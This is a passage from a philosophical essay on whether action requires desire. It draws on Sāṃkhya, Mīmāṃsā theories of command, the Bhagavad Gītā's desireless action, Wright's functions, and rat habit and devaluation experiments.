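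The defender has a good reply to the claim that milk can flow for the calf only because of a wish, but he has more trouble explaining how nature acts without one. In the next verse, Īśvarakṛṣṇa says that nature acts to release the spirit as people act to relieve a longing. People who do that have desires, so this comparison suggests that nature has something like a desire, while the milk example suggested that it needn't. One candidate is *rajas*, one of nature's three constituents, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the principle of change, energy and passion. But *rajas* is at work in every change, from earthquakes to anger, so it might explain why nature moves at all, but not why it moves towards the release of spirits.

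### Wright's account of functions

There is now a better explanation of why milk flows for the calf. Cows whose milk fed their calves had more surviving descendants than cows whose milk didn't, and today's cows inherited their udders. Larry Wright turned explanations of this form into a definition in his article "Functions" (1973). As *Functional explanation* sets it out, a thing's function is to do F if two conditions hold:

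1. the thing is there because it does F; and
2. F is a result of the thing's being there.

In *Functions*, Godfrey-Smith (1993) says Wright's article "decisively re-oriented" the debate, and he regards much of philosophers' work on functions over the next twenty years as refinement of Wright's idea.

Wright's account needed refining, as the example of a pebble in a stream shows. Suppose the pebble props up a rock, and the rock keeps the current from washing the pebble away. Propping up the rock is then both a result of the pebble's being there and the reason it stays there. By Wright's conditions, that makes it the pebble's function, which can't be right. The example raises the same problem for the idea of serving an end, since the pebble persists because of what it brings about. Both definitions include cases they should exclude, a fault Nyāya calls over-coverage.

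The usual repair appeals to selection. Buller gives one standard formulation, on which a trait has the function of producing an effect if, at some point in evolutionary history, the trait was selected over alternatives because it had produced that effect. Milk passes this test, but the pebble doesn't, because it didn't get where it is by doing better than other pebbles. The test also covers the cow whose calf has died. Her milk isn't feeding a calf, so taken alone it fails Wright's second condition. But it is still *for* feeding calves, because that is what milk did for the cows she descends from, whether or not she remembers anything.

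This history supports the Sāṃkhya defender's claim about milk, but not his claim about nature. In his system nature is single and eternal. It had no ancestors and never competed with another nature that was worse at releasing spirits, so selection can't explain why it works towards their release. If he replies that nature simply works this way, without further explanation, then milk is a poor comparison, because what it does for the calf does have an explanation. Śaṅkara was right that something here needed explaining, but wrong to assume that only an intelligent director could explain it.

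### Rats and sucrose pellets

The milk needn't ever have had a desire behind it, but many habits once did. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, gives the example of switching on a light. Someone may do it because she needs light to read by, or just because she has walked into a dark room, and we can't tell which from the movement of her hand. In the second case, she may go on doing it after the switch has broken.

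In 1981 the Cambridge psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published an experiment to test this. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and gave them another kind regardless of what they did. They then removed the lever and used lithium chloride injections to make some rats ill after eating the pellets they had worked for, and others ill after eating the free ones. Each group learned to avoid the food that had preceded its illness. Finally, the researchers returned the lever, but pressing it no longer produced food.

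The absence of pellets during the test matters most. If pellets had still arrived, a rat could have tasted the nasty food and gradually stopped pressing, as it would with any action that began to turn out badly. Without them, it could rely only on what it had already learned, that pressing brings those pellets and that they are bad. The rats that had turned against the food they used to work for pressed less than the others. Illness alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill.

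de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, explain what a rat needs in order to react in this way. It must know that the action leads to the outcome, and it must be able to evaluate that outcome in the light of its present needs and use the evaluation to decide whether to act. This is close to Viśvanātha's account of means-cognition, down to the emphasis on the present. His man who has eaten his fill, and so eats no more, would pass the test. Some experimenters in fact use this very method, and let a rat eat as many pellets as it likes just before they give it the lever.

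Viśvanātha's account does not allow for a man who has eaten his fill and carries on out of habit, and longer training seems to produce similar behaviour in rats. In a 1982 study, Adams compared rats that had earned 100 pellets with rats that had earned 500, one for each press of a lever. Illness then made both groups dislike the pellets. The first group pressed less than similar rats that still liked them, but the second pressed about as much as ever. The usual explanation is that an association between the box and the movement had come to control the second group's behaviour, so that the sight of the lever was enough to make them press.

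Whether pressing becomes a habit depends on more than the number of presses. Nelson describes an earlier experiment in which Adams trained rats for only five days. In one session every press produced a pellet. In the other four, which lasted thirty minutes each, a press produced a pellet only after an interval that varied around a minute, so pressing faster brought little extra food. These rats ignored the devaluation in the test without food. When the lever began to deliver pellets again, they pressed less than the controls, so they had come to dislike the pellets. Nelson's own experiments suggest that habits form once a rat is responding at a steady rate, and that a change in the schedule or the size of the reward can make even a thoroughly trained rat sensitive to the value of the food again.

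Some rats remain sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training, as Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla reported in 1985. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, animals that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions pressed the alcohol lever less, on average, when they had access to alcohol just before the test than when they had access to sucrose. Individual rats varied a good deal, with some becoming less sensitive over time and others more sensitive.

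### Tests for belief and desire in animals

Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson turned this method into a general rule in "The Intentionality of Animal Action" (1990). They held that we shouldn't explain an animal's action by a belief and a desire unless experiments show that it depends on both. The belief criterion requires the action to depend on the relation between the action and its result, so that it changes appropriately when an experimenter changes that relation. The desire criterion requires the action to depend on the result's value to the animal, which devaluation tests. An experimenter can test the belief criterion with an omission schedule, on which the food comes only if the animal doesn't perform the action.

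Some behaviour that looks purposeful fails the belief test. Wayne Hershberger put chicks in a runway where the food bowl moved away when they walked towards it and came closer when they walked away. They kept walking towards it. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) describes a pigeon that had learned to expect food whenever a small light came on, and pecked at the light. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever it pecked. Since it pecked every time, the light stopped predicting food, and the pecking died out. Food then followed the light again, so the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

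Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that such animals may reasonably believe that approach works, since the chicks still got food on about 30 per cent of occasions, which might have been enough to sustain the belief. Heyes and Dickinson reply that this doesn't fit the pigeon's cycle. The pigeon started pecking again after it got food by *not* pecking, but an animal with a belief about what pecking achieves should have concluded that it was better not to peck. This seems to me the better argument about the pigeon, but it doesn't show that the pigeon doesn't want food. The pigeon may want food very much without knowing how its pecking affects whether it gets any.

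Allen and Bekoff also complained that no single experiment can refute the claim that an animal has a belief or a desire, because one can always blame some other assumption. Heyes and Dickinson agree, and give the example of training hungry rats to work for sugar solution and then making them thirsty, which should change how much they want it. Dickinson and Dawson found that this shift does change what rats do, provided that they have already had sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty. Without that experience, a thirsty rat apparently doesn't know what the solution is worth to it, so if it goes on working as before, that doesn't show that desire has nothing to do with its behaviour.

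This result fits Vātsyāyana's view that desire arises from memory, since at least one desire in rats seems to depend on an earlier taste.

Allen and Bekoff also object that behaviour might fail both tests and still be a sign of a belief or desire. A man who blushes because he thinks everyone is looking at him isn't blushing to achieve anything, but the blush still reveals what he thinks. Heyes and Dickinson accept that such cases may exist, but ask how anyone could distinguish them, in an animal, from reactions that involve no thought. Evolution has made many automatic reactions look sensible in the places where they normally occur, so we have to put the animal somewhere unusual, where the automatic reaction is no longer the sensible one. Without such a requirement, they say, we would have no grounds for denying that a sunflower that turns to the light has beliefs and desires.

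### Habits in people

Psychologists have found it hard to repeat the overtraining result in humans. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people for either one day or three to press keys for two snacks, then had them eat one of the snacks until they had had enough of it. Those trained for three days kept pressing for the snack they no longer wanted. De Wit and colleagues failed to produce the same effect in five experiments, two of which used Tricomi's task.

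One of the five used electric shocks instead of snacks. A white rectangle on the left or right of a screen warned 74 Cambridge students of a shock to the wrist on that side, which they could prevent by pressing the pedal on the same side in time. One group had two practice trials with each signal and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the students so, and counted how often they still pressed the pedal for that side. The extra practice didn't make the students more likely to keep pressing it.

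Two other teams also found no effect of training with Tricomi's task, but interpreted their results differently. Most participants in both groups didn't press less for the unwanted snack, so the researchers proposed that a single day was enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, doubt that these were habits. Someone who is full may keep earning snacks to eat later, or because she thinks a high score will please the experimenter, or because there is nothing else to do. So they used money instead, and changed one of the two outcomes from a gain into a loss. Among 107 students, those with three days of training showed no more signs of habit than those with one. Most of the students adjusted to the change, and those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood it.

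The same doubt applies to some of the work on rats. According to *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, illness often devalues food incompletely, because a rat that presses the lever still has to go to the food tray to eat and can refuse the food there. Continued pressing is therefore weaker evidence of a habit than it first appears. However, the chance to refuse food can't easily explain why Adams's rats reacted to devaluation after 100 pellets and not after 500, since both groups had it.

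None of this rules out habits. Nelson quotes a man who, on his way to get his car out, stopped to put on his Wellington boots and gardening jacket. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues themselves cite experiments in which people fell back on a well-practised response when they had to answer very quickly, but gave the right one when they had more time. People in most laboratory tasks may have a habit but also have time to override it.

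### Whether the distinction rescues the thesis

An overtrained rat presses the lever because earlier presses brought food. Its pressing therefore serves an end in roughly Wright's sense, as milk does, though through learning rather than natural selection. The defender of the thesis says that the rat doesn't *pursue* the food by pressing. If his only evidence is that the rat keeps pressing when it no longer wants the food, he is making sensitivity to desire part of what he means by pursuit. That makes his thesis true by definition, and he could dismiss any counterexample in the same way.

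He can avoid this by using tests that don't mention what the creature wants, such as James's obstacles and the belief criterion. If a rat keeps pressing when pressing delays the food, its pressing isn't directed at getting food, whether it is hungry or full. Milk also fails these tests, since it flows for a dead calf and doesn't seek out a live one. Once we identify pursuit in this way, the thesis could turn out to be false. It predicts that whatever finds new ways to reach a result, and drops the ways that stop working, will also give up when the result loses its value.

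The following case would refute the thesis. Suppose the man on his way to the car had found the boots missing from the porch, searched the house, and got them down from a high shelf, all without wanting to garden or having any other use for them. He would have passed James's test and failed the test of value. The defender would probably say that the man wanted his boots for those few minutes. But without some sign of this apart from the search, the defender would again be using "desire" only in the thin sense. Butterfill's *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* argues on other grounds that no single model fits every purposive action. If that is right, the thesis may be true of only one kind of action.

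Breathing is the hardest actual case for the defender, because it adjusts to obstacles and continues whether or not the person wants it to. I think the defender can still exclude it, using Bennett's point about the newborn. The responses are few (breathing harder, gasping and turning the head), and a few reflexes would account for all of them. If sleepers regularly got up and opened a window without waking, it would be much harder to deny that they were pursuing air.

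We can't run such a test on nature as Īśvarakṛṣṇa describes it, because nobody can obstruct it or make liberation worthless to it. He says that it stops acting for a spirit that has seen it, as a dancer stops when the audience has watched her dance. Stopping at success is one sign that something is pursuing a goal, but we have only his word that nature stops. At most he has described something with a goal and no consciousness, which refutes the conceptual reading only if desire has to be conscious.

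The distinction between serving and pursuing is useful, but it can't show that desire is a separate state. The rats that stopped pressing had learned something new about the pellets, and someone who thinks that desires are beliefs could say that nothing else had changed. The experiments with hunger and thirst are better evidence. Two rats may have had the same training and tasted the sugar solution both when hungry and when thirsty. If one is then tested hungry and the other thirsty, they behave differently, even though they have had the same chances to learn what pressing brings and what the solution is like. They resemble the pair of patients that the argument about Ruth required, who agree about the treatment although only one of them goes. The natural explanation is that the rats differ in what they want, and a philosopher who disagrees has to say that thirst changes what a rat believes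 about the solution.

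## Knowledge and command as motives in Mīmāṃsā

A rat can learn what a lever brings by pressing it, but nobody can learn what a sacrifice brings by performing one. Kataoka, in *The Evolution of Bhāvanā and Niyoga*, quotes an early critic who observed that the pleasure of a massage lasts only as long as the massage, whereas a man who sacrifices to get cattle sees no cattle when he has finished. Mīmāṃsā authors answered that we know of the connection between a sacrifice and its result only from the Veda, which contains commands such as "one who desires heaven should sacrifice". They then had to explain how such a command moves a person to act, since the man who hears it already wanted heaven and had not acted.

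### What the word "desires" contributes

Two early teachers, Bādari and Jaimini, disagreed about the word "desires" in this command. We know of this mainly from Śabara. Bādari held that the sacrifice is the thing to achieve, and that the desire for heaven only determines who has to perform it. In his view, heaven will come to the sacrificer of its own accord, and no word in the command presents the sacrifice as producing it. The command doesn't even specify whether the sacrificer wants heaven for himself or someone else.

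Jaimini took the sentence to mean "one should bring about heaven by means of a sacrifice". Śabara defends him by appealing to ordinary motives. He explains that "heaven" is a word for pleasure, and that people exert themselves for pleasure, while a sacrifice is hard work. It would be incoherent for a man to desire one thing and produce another. Somebody who says that a person who wants to collect firewood should go to the forest means that going there will enable the person to collect some. Śabara also relies on grammar. The Sanskrit verb for "should sacrifice" has an ending that speakers use when the result of an action goes to the agent.

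Bādari's side could reply that the sacrifice must work because the command would otherwise be pointless. Śabara objects that water doesn't gain the power to burn just because it is otherwise useless to a man who wants to burn something. The objection is good, but his own reading depends partly on the same worry, since he too argues that the command would be pointless unless heaven were the aim. Bādari's reading stays closer to the words, while Jaimini's better explains why anyone would perform the sacrifice. Kataoka traces Kumārila's and Maṇḍana's theories back to Jaimini, and Prabhākara's back to Bādari.

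### Kumārila on bringing something about

According to Kumārila, a verb such as "sacrifices" expresses both a particular act and the general activity of bringing something into being, which he calls bhāvanā. If someone asks "What is he doing?" and the answer is "He is reciting", the question is about the general activity and the answer gives the particular act. A person who has to bring something about needs to know what, by what means, and how. In the command about heaven, heaven is what he should bring about, sacrificing is the means, and the smaller rites that accompany the sacrifice are the how.

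Bhāvanā begins before any visible movement. Freschi (2009), in *Maṇḍana's definition of action*, reports that Kumārila defined it as the interruption of a previous state of rest. Maṇḍana took "rest" to include mental rest and identified bhāvanā with effort. On this view, bhāvanā is close to the effort that Nyāya authors place between desire and movement.

But "Caitra cooks" also expresses a bhāvanā, and it doesn't make anyone cook. To explain what is special about commands, Kumārila introduced a second, linguistic bhāvanā. This is a force in the verbal ending that brings about the hearer's effort, just as the effort brings about heaven. Freschi's *Bhāvanā and Speech Acts* (2009) notes that Kumārila doesn't specify what links the force to the ending. He did hold that the force works through the hearer's awareness of the command, which depends on knowing what the words mean, as David's *Action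 Theory and Scriptural Exegesis in Early Advaita-Vedānta (1)* (2013) explains. So, unlike a push in the back, the force can't move someone who knows no Sanskrit.

Kumārila makes desire one of the causes of effort. Freschi (2010) explains in *Prescriptions embedding actions* that, in his school, whatever a command is to bring about must be somehow desirable. Effort isn't desirable in itself, but heaven makes it desirable indirectly. Kumārila himself thought that even a fool acts only for a purpose. Keating (2025), in *Kumarila on the First Personal Pronoun*, quotes his claim that a person who doesn't think "The result of this action will be mine" will act only by accident. Taken strictly, this rules out working for someone else's benefit unless the helper also expects to benefit.

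The command and the desire now seem to be competing explanations of why a man sacrifices. If he wants heaven and learns that sacrificing will get it for him, it isn't clear what the linguistic force adds. Prabhākara gave the command a larger role, and Maṇḍana left the force out of his account.

### Prabhākara on something to be done

According to Cummins (2021), in *Prabhākara's Subversion of Śabara's Theory of Human Motivational Behaviour*, Prabhākara thinks a person responds to a command in two steps. A man first hears the command, recognises that it applies to him because he desires heaven, and feels an impulse to obey. He works out only afterwards that sacrificing must lead to heaven, since otherwise the Veda would be misleading him. At the first step, his desire marks him as someone who has to act, as Bādari also held. Height does the same in the instruction "short people go to the left;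 tall people go to the right". Tall people don't go to the right in order to be tall, or because anyone has promised them something for going.

The man acts because he is aware that he has something to do (kārya), or that a command (niyoga) applies to him. Prabhākara's follower Śālikanātha defines kārya as something that an act can achieve and that takes precedence over the act. So the man has an end, which is to fulfil the command, but he need not have wanted to fulfil it before he heard it.

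In one argument, Prabhākara says that a command to sacrifice can't address the agent, because nobody is the agent of a sacrifice until he starts to perform it, and so nobody could recognise himself in the command beforehand. It must instead address a "commandee" (niyojya). Freschi distinguishes five stages, starting with desire, which makes someone a desirer, then the person under command, then the person responsible for the rite, and finally the agent. A reader who commented on Cummins's post objected that only the title of agent depends on the action, while the person who will act already exists. The sentence "Theodore will make pasta tonight" raises the same puzzle, although it isn't a command. The objection seems right, and Śabara could say that the command addresses whoever wants heaven.

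The experience of receiving a command gives Prabhākara better support. In *Why do people respond to commands?*, Freschi (2020) agrees with Prabhākara's followers that we feel commanded before we start to analyse what we have to do. Cummins imagines his doctoral supervisor telling him to shoot himself in the foot. On Prabhākara's view, Cummins would feel an impulse to do it, but thinking of his own interests would then stop that impulse. Similarly, a brahmin might feel the impulse to sacrifice but go off to relax by the river instead.

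These examples illustrate the theory but also show its limits. On Cummins's reading, the man who desires heaven won't carry out the sacrifice unless he knows it will get him there, so desire for the result regains a causal role at the second step.

Another view, which Freschi connects with the grammarian Bhartṛhari, attributes obedience to an inborn inclination like the one that makes babies suck. Freschi (2020), in *A preliminary understanding of Maṇḍana’s pratibhā*, asks whether anything without content could incite a person to act. It seems unlikely, because an urge without content might make a brahmin stand up but wouldn't direct him to the altar rather than the river.

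### Maṇḍana on the means to something wanted

Maṇḍana begins his own account with the problem that orders, requests and permissions all express what a speaker wants or allows, while Mīmāṃsā thinkers held that the Veda has no author. He therefore adds a fourth kind of utterance, instruction. Orders and requests serve the speaker. Permission serves a hearer who has already set about doing something, and instruction serves one who hasn't. One of his examples is a cowherd who says "Take this path!" to a traveller. The cowherd is too lowly to give orders, has no reason to request something that benefits only the traveller, and can't permit what the traveller hasn't set out to do. He is letting the traveller know which path leads to his destination.

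Maṇḍana then claims that every command works in this way. A command's so-called power to impel is only a property of the commanded act, namely that it is a means to something the hearer wants. This applies even to a king's order. Vācaspati, who commented on Maṇḍana's *Vidhiviveka* in the ninth or tenth century, explains that a servant obeys because a satisfied king may reward him or at least do him no harm. To command an act is therefore to describe it, and the description can be true or false. Desire is part of what the hearer comes to know, since he learns that the act is a means to something he *wants*.

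Freschi counts it as an advantage that Maṇḍana's theory explains obedience and unprompted action in the same way. But the theory makes commands look too much like statements. David points out that we can say "This medicine is good for your health, you should take it!" without repeating ourselves. Maṇḍana could answer that the first half mentions health and the second adds that the patient wants to be healthy. The seventeenth-century Mīmāṃsā author Āpadeva records an example that rules out this answer. A speaker tells someone that the twilight worship is his means to a desired result, and that he should therefore do it. If "do it" meant only that the worship was such a means, the speaker would be giving a statement as the reason for itself.

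Śālikanātha objects that being a means and being something to be done are different in kind. Vācaspati restates the objection by comparing them to fire and snow, because a means is already real and what is to be done is not. This objection is less damaging, because it can be true today that an unbuilt bridge would shorten the journey, and a sacrifice not yet performed can likewise already be the way to heaven.

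The *śyena*, a rite for killing an enemy by sorcery, is more awkward for Maṇḍana. Śabara insists that the Veda only informs a man who wants to harm his enemy that this rite is the means, and does not say that he ought to perform it. Maṇḍana denies any real difference between informing someone of a means and telling him to act, so he seems committed to saying that the Veda tells the vengeful man to perform the rite. He does limit instruction to "pure" human goals. David thinks this may be meant to exclude such rites, although Vācaspati interprets the word differently. But if a command also conveys that the goal is proper, it does more than describe a means. Maṇḍana would do better to reply that the rite leads to the sacrificer's own downfall, and so isn't on balance a means to what he wants.

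### Rites that promise no reward

A person performs an elective rite only if he wants its result, and he has to follow the instructions exactly. Compulsory rites are due either at fixed times, like the daily agnihotra, or on particular occasions, like an eclipse or the birth of a son, and it is enough to do as much of them as one can. Freschi (2023), in *Maṇḍana on sacrificial duties*, explains why this division troubles Maṇḍana. If every command describes a means to a result, the agnihotra must bring something that people want every day. It would also be hard to see why an imperfect performance should be good enough for a compulsory rite when it would spoil an elective one.

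Prabhākara's followers can explain the compulsory rites more easily. They hold that all sacrifices are compulsory, and that the mention of a result only identifies who has to perform them. Kataoka notes that in Bādari's scheme, being alive identifies who has to perform the daily rites, just as desiring heaven identifies who has to perform the elective ones. A living man therefore has to perform the daily rites whatever he wants. Their opponents reply that nobody makes an effort without expecting to gain from it. Vācaspati holds that actions are painful in themselves, and that only the prospect of pleasure can overcome this.

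The missing result could be happiness. Freschi (2010), in *stoicism in mimamsa*, explains that "heaven" means happiness and everyone longs for happiness until they die, so the condition for performing the agnihotra never lapses. This explains why the duty lasts a lifetime, but not why it falls due every day. Someone who wants to be happy in the long run might reasonably miss a morning. The explanation also leaves little difference between the daily rites and elective rites for people who desire heaven.

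The rite for a newborn son is an even harder case, because the command mentions the birth but no desire. Freschi (2010), in *necessity of desire*, discusses the answer of Rāmānujācārya, a follower of Prabhākara and not the Vedānta philosopher Rāmānuja. In her account, no desire is needed to identify the father as the person who must act, but he still needs one in order to act. For Rāmānujācārya, this desire is the wish of cultivated people not to neglect what they have to do, since duty (dharma) is itself one of the goals of human life. He thus treats desire as a motive again, whereas Prabhākara had used it only to identify who has to act.

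This wish would explain why an imperfect performance suffices, since a father who has done what he can has neglected nothing. But he can see skipping the rite as neglect only if he already thinks that he has to perform it. His knowledge of the duty therefore gives rise to the wish, which is close to what Prabhākara claimed. Maṇḍana needs a desire that the father has independently of the duty. The father could have one if omitting the rite brought some separate misfortune, but then escaping that misfortune would be a reward for performing the rite after all.

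### The dispute between Prabhākara's followers and Nyāya

Later Nyāya authors took something from both sides. David calls the result a strange combination of ideas that Indian philosophers had treated as incompatible for centuries. Viśvanātha's conditions for acting include one that goes back to Śālikanātha, that the act must be within the person's power, and one that goes back to Maṇḍana, means-cognition. The Nyāya authors illustrate the need for means-cognition with walking round in circles. It is easy and harmless, but people don't normally do it because it's no use to them.

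According to *Analysis of Action*, Prabhākara's followers agree with Nyāya that a desire to act comes before effort, but deny that this desire depends on any thought of benefit. They hold that a person desires to do something when he identifies himself with the act as one for him to accomplish.

The example of walking in circles refutes Prabhākara's followers only if "to be done" means no more than "possible". They can reply that nobody has commanded people to walk in circles. But nobody commands people to eat lunch either, so they need another reason why eating lunch is to be done and walking in circles isn't. Gaṅgābhaṭṭa, in his *Bhāṭṭacintāmaṇi*, explains that the sense that one must do something can come only from believing that it is useful and not too harmful. This explains why lunch is to be done, but it concedes the main point to Nyāya.

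Duty raises a similar problem for Maṇḍana's theory. Pārthasārathi, who defends the theory in one of his works, asserts that knowing of an obligation never causes action, because people always act on seeing that something is a means to what they desire. He would have to say that Ruth sees booking the dentist again during her low spell as a means to something she desires. A follower of Prabhākara can accept her explanation that she is only doing what people ought to do. On this account, she sees that the rule applies to her, forms a desire to make the appointment, and picks up the telephone. This is the more natural description of Ruth, but it still includes a desire, if only in the thin sense.

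### How intellectual is Maṇḍana's theory?

Freschi describes Maṇḍana's theory of motivation as intellectual, because it holds that people act on coming to know something. She acknowledges that the theory has difficulty explaining the lazy person who understands what would be best and doesn't do it, and suggests that Maṇḍana may have been describing ideal agents. A reader commented that desire seems indispensable to the theory, since the act must lead to a *desired* end, and if the desire faded, the knowledge would no longer motivate anyone. Freschi agreed that desire is important but doubted that it is enough, since someone may want very much to stop smoking, know how to, and still not do it.

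She is right about smokers, but they have both the knowledge and the desire, so their failure isn't evidence that knowledge could move people to act without desire.

Vācaspati, at least, didn't think that knowledge could move people to act without desire. He writes that being a means to pleasure incites people to do painful things "because it arouses desire". The sacrificer therefore has two desires, one for heaven before he hears the command and one to sacrifice once he has understood it. There is still a good reason to say that the knowledge in between moves him, because he already wanted heaven but didn't sacrifice until he learned that sacrificing was a means to it. The reader who commented on Freschi's post adds that a desire for some end is common to all the ways of reaching it, whereas the knowledge picks out one of them.

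It is less clear whether a person must actually desire heaven or need only believe that he does. Suppose two neighbours hear that sacrificing leads to heaven. One wants heaven, and the other mistakenly thinks he does because his family always has. Both think of the sacrifice as a means to something they want. If the second man sets about it as readily as the first, believing that one has a desire can take the place of having it, and the theory is as intellectual as Freschi's description suggests. If he keeps finding reasons to put it off, the first man's desire helped move him to act. Maṇḍana's claim that nobody acts without knowing an act to be a means to what he desires doesn't settle which would happen. Vācaspati would have to say that the second man acts only if the thought arouses a desire in him as well.

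The desire to sacrifice resembles what Nagel calls a motivated desire, because it results from learning something. But Nagel thought that a motivated desire need not depend on an earlier desire, whereas the desire to sacrifice depends on the desire for heaven. For Śabara, the desire for heaven needs no further reason, because heaven is pleasure. Prabhākara's followers come closer to Nagel when they describe a desire to act that someone forms simply on seeing that an act is his to do.

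## Goals without desires in the Bhagavad Gītā and its interpreters

According to Prabhākara's followers, a man can undertake a sacrifice simply because he sees that it is his to do. In the Bhagavad Gītā, a dialogue in the sixth book of the epic Mahābhārata, the god Krishna asks for something similar on a battlefield. Arjuna, who commands one of the armies, sees his relatives on the other side and refuses to fight. Krishna, his charioteer, tells him to fight anyway, but without desire.

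Lehtonen (2025), in *The Ethical Dilemma in the Bhagavadgita*, quotes the main verses in Georg Feuerstein's translation. At 2.47–48 Krishna tells Arjuna that his "rightful-interest" is in action alone, never in its fruit, and that he should remain "the same in success and failure". He also warns Arjuna against attachment to inaction. At 6.1 he says that a true renouncer "performs the action to be done, regardless of action's fruit". "To be done" translates kārya, the word Prabhākara also used. Later writers call this way of acting niṣkāmakarma, or desireless action, a term that doesn't occur in the Gītā itself.

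The advice is puzzling because each of these claims looks true:

1. Krishna tells Arjuna to act without desire.
2. He means Arjuna to fight on purpose.
3. Nobody can act on purpose without a desire.

If all three are true, Arjuna can't do what Krishna tells him. Some interpreters therefore dismiss the advice as nonsense. Others, as Framarin reports, reject the second claim and say that Krishna isn't recommending intentional action. They could cite 18.59–60, where Krishna warns Arjuna that if he decides not to fight, nature will compel him to. Simon Brodbeck thinks Krishna believes that everything is fixed in advance, and talks about duty only so that Arjuna will think he is choosing. But an action can be both fixed and intentional. Even if Arjuna was always going to be persuaded, he fights because Krishna persuaded him, and he does so intentionally.

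### Banning only some desires

Most modern interpreters keep the third claim and qualify the first. Framarin quotes Rajendra Prasad's example of a man who accepts an unwanted drink from his boss because he wants to please him. If we can always find a desire like this behind an intentional action, Krishna must be objecting only to certain desires, and the interpreter has to say which.

The obvious reading is that Krishna forbids only selfish desires. At 3.25 he says that the wise should act unattached, "desiring to accomplish the world's welfare". Christina Chuang calls this "benevolent action", and Sandeep Sreekumar similarly holds that Arjuna must detach himself from every consequence that would benefit him. Framarin objects that a sage would presumably treat his own wound. Krishna may instead forbid only *excessively* selfish desires, but getting rid of those wouldn't get rid of excessively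 selfish actions. A child may take more than his share of a cake just because he wants to eat cake, with no desire to have more than his brother.

Lehtonen adds a difficulty specific to Arjuna, who is already worried about other people. Arjuna refuses to fight because he can't see what good it would do to kill his relatives, so advice to be less selfish would not address his objection. In chapter 11 Krishna tells him that the warriors facing him will die whether or not he fights, which makes it hard to see how he could be fighting for the sake of the difference it makes to them.

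Another proposal is that Krishna forbids desires for results but permits a desire for the action itself. This is closer to the text, since he repeatedly mentions the "fruit" of action. But actions include some of their results. In the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright's example of opening a window, the window's being open is the result of the act, and fresh air in the room is a consequence. Nobody can mean to open a window without meaning it to be open, so Krishna could at most be forbidding desires for consequences. Yet von Wright also pointed out that we can describe the same act as letting in fresh air, and then the fresh air is its result. Similarly, if Arjuna describes what he is doing as "winning the kingdom" rather than "fighting", victory becomes part of the action he may desire. The interpreter would need a rule about which descriptions count, and the verses don't contain one.

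### Framarin's alternative

Framarin rejects the third claim. He borrows Schueler's two senses of "desire" and takes the broad one to mean only a person's purpose, or goal in acting. He agrees that nobody acts intentionally without a purpose but denies that a purpose must involve a desire in the narrower sense.

Framarin's first argument starts from a rule among Indian interpreters that one may abandon the literal meaning of a passage only if it leads to a clear contradiction. He says that the supposed link between action and desire can justify a non-literal reading of the Gītā only if it is so obvious that the text's author couldn't have missed it. He thinks the link between action and purpose is that obvious, but the link between action and a separate state of desire isn't, even if most modern philosophers believe in it. So we have no reason to assume from the outset that Krishna doesn't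 mean what he says.

This is a good, modest argument. It would work even if Smith were right about motivation, because an author can hold a false theory without contradicting himself. *The Desire You Are Required to Get Rid of* (Framarin 2006) also defends the bolder claims that action requires only a goal and that the Indian tradition requires nothing more for action.

Framarin's view also differs from that of philosophers such as McDowell, who hold that a belief can move someone on its own. Framarin holds that a belief and a purpose move the agent together. Arjuna fights because his purpose is to do his duty as a warrior and he believes that fighting is the way to do it. Prasad's man has the purpose of pleasing his boss, but this does not settle whether he also has a separate desire to please him.

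Krishna presents himself as an example of someone who acts with a goal but has nothing to gain. At 3.22 he says that there is nothing in the three worlds that he lacks or still has to obtain, yet he goes on acting, because the worlds would fall into ruin if he stopped. But three verses later, in the line about "desiring" the world's welfare, the Sanskrit word is cikīrṣu, which is closely related to cikīrṣā, Viśvanātha's term for the desire to act. If the word is taken strictly, Krishna is recommending a desire. Framarin could reply that words of this form often mean only "intending to do", which is plausible here because Krishna says in the same sentence that the wise are unattached.

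### Purposes and desires in other Indian texts

The bolder claim about the Indian tradition needs evidence from outside the Gītā. *The purpose of Darśana-Śāstra* (2023) quotes one of the best pieces, a maxim of Kumārila's: *prayojanam anuddiśya na mando 'pi pravartate* (without aiming at a purpose, not even a fool sets to work). Kumārila uses *prayojana*, a purpose or use, rather than *kāma*, *rāga* or *icchā*, which are words for desire. The same page gives two stock examples of pointless effort, inspecting a crow's teeth and beating water.

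So far this fits Framarin's view. But the next line quoted there is the question of who would take up a subject before its purpose has been stated. A statement of purpose attracts only readers who care about that purpose, and Kumārila himself counts desire among the causes of effort. The maxim shows that an Indian author could state a condition on action without mentioning desire, but not that he thought people could act without desire.

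Manusmṛti 2.4 seems to contradict Framarin outright. The Manusmṛti is a law book in verse that tradition attributes to Manu, the ancestor of mankind. Jha (1920), in *Manusmriti with the Commentary of Medhatithi*, translates the second half of the verse as "whatever a man does is the outcome of desire". This time the word for desire is kāma, which is much harder to interpret as a mere purpose.

Jha's heading, however, marks the verse as the end of an objector's case. Indian authors often set out an opponent's view at length before answering it. Manu has said at 2.2 that it isn't right to be absorbed in desires, and the objector replies that without desires nobody would do anything. The commentator Medhātithi gives the objector the example of a boy learning to recite the Veda. The objector says that speech, unlike thunder, never occurs without desire. Someone asks why, in that case, the boy's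 elders have to beat him. In Jha's translation, the objector answers that the beating arouses his desire. Perhaps it does, since the boy presumably wants the beating to stop. But if whatever gets him to recite counts as arousing a desire, the objector is using "desire" in the thin sense.

Medhātithi replies that Manu forbids only the desire for a reward, and only in the compulsory rites, which promise none. He similarly explains Manu's phrase "without desires" at 12.89 as meaning, in Jha's translation, without desire for any reward. So Medhātithi rejects the objector's conclusion but not the premise that people always act from some desire.

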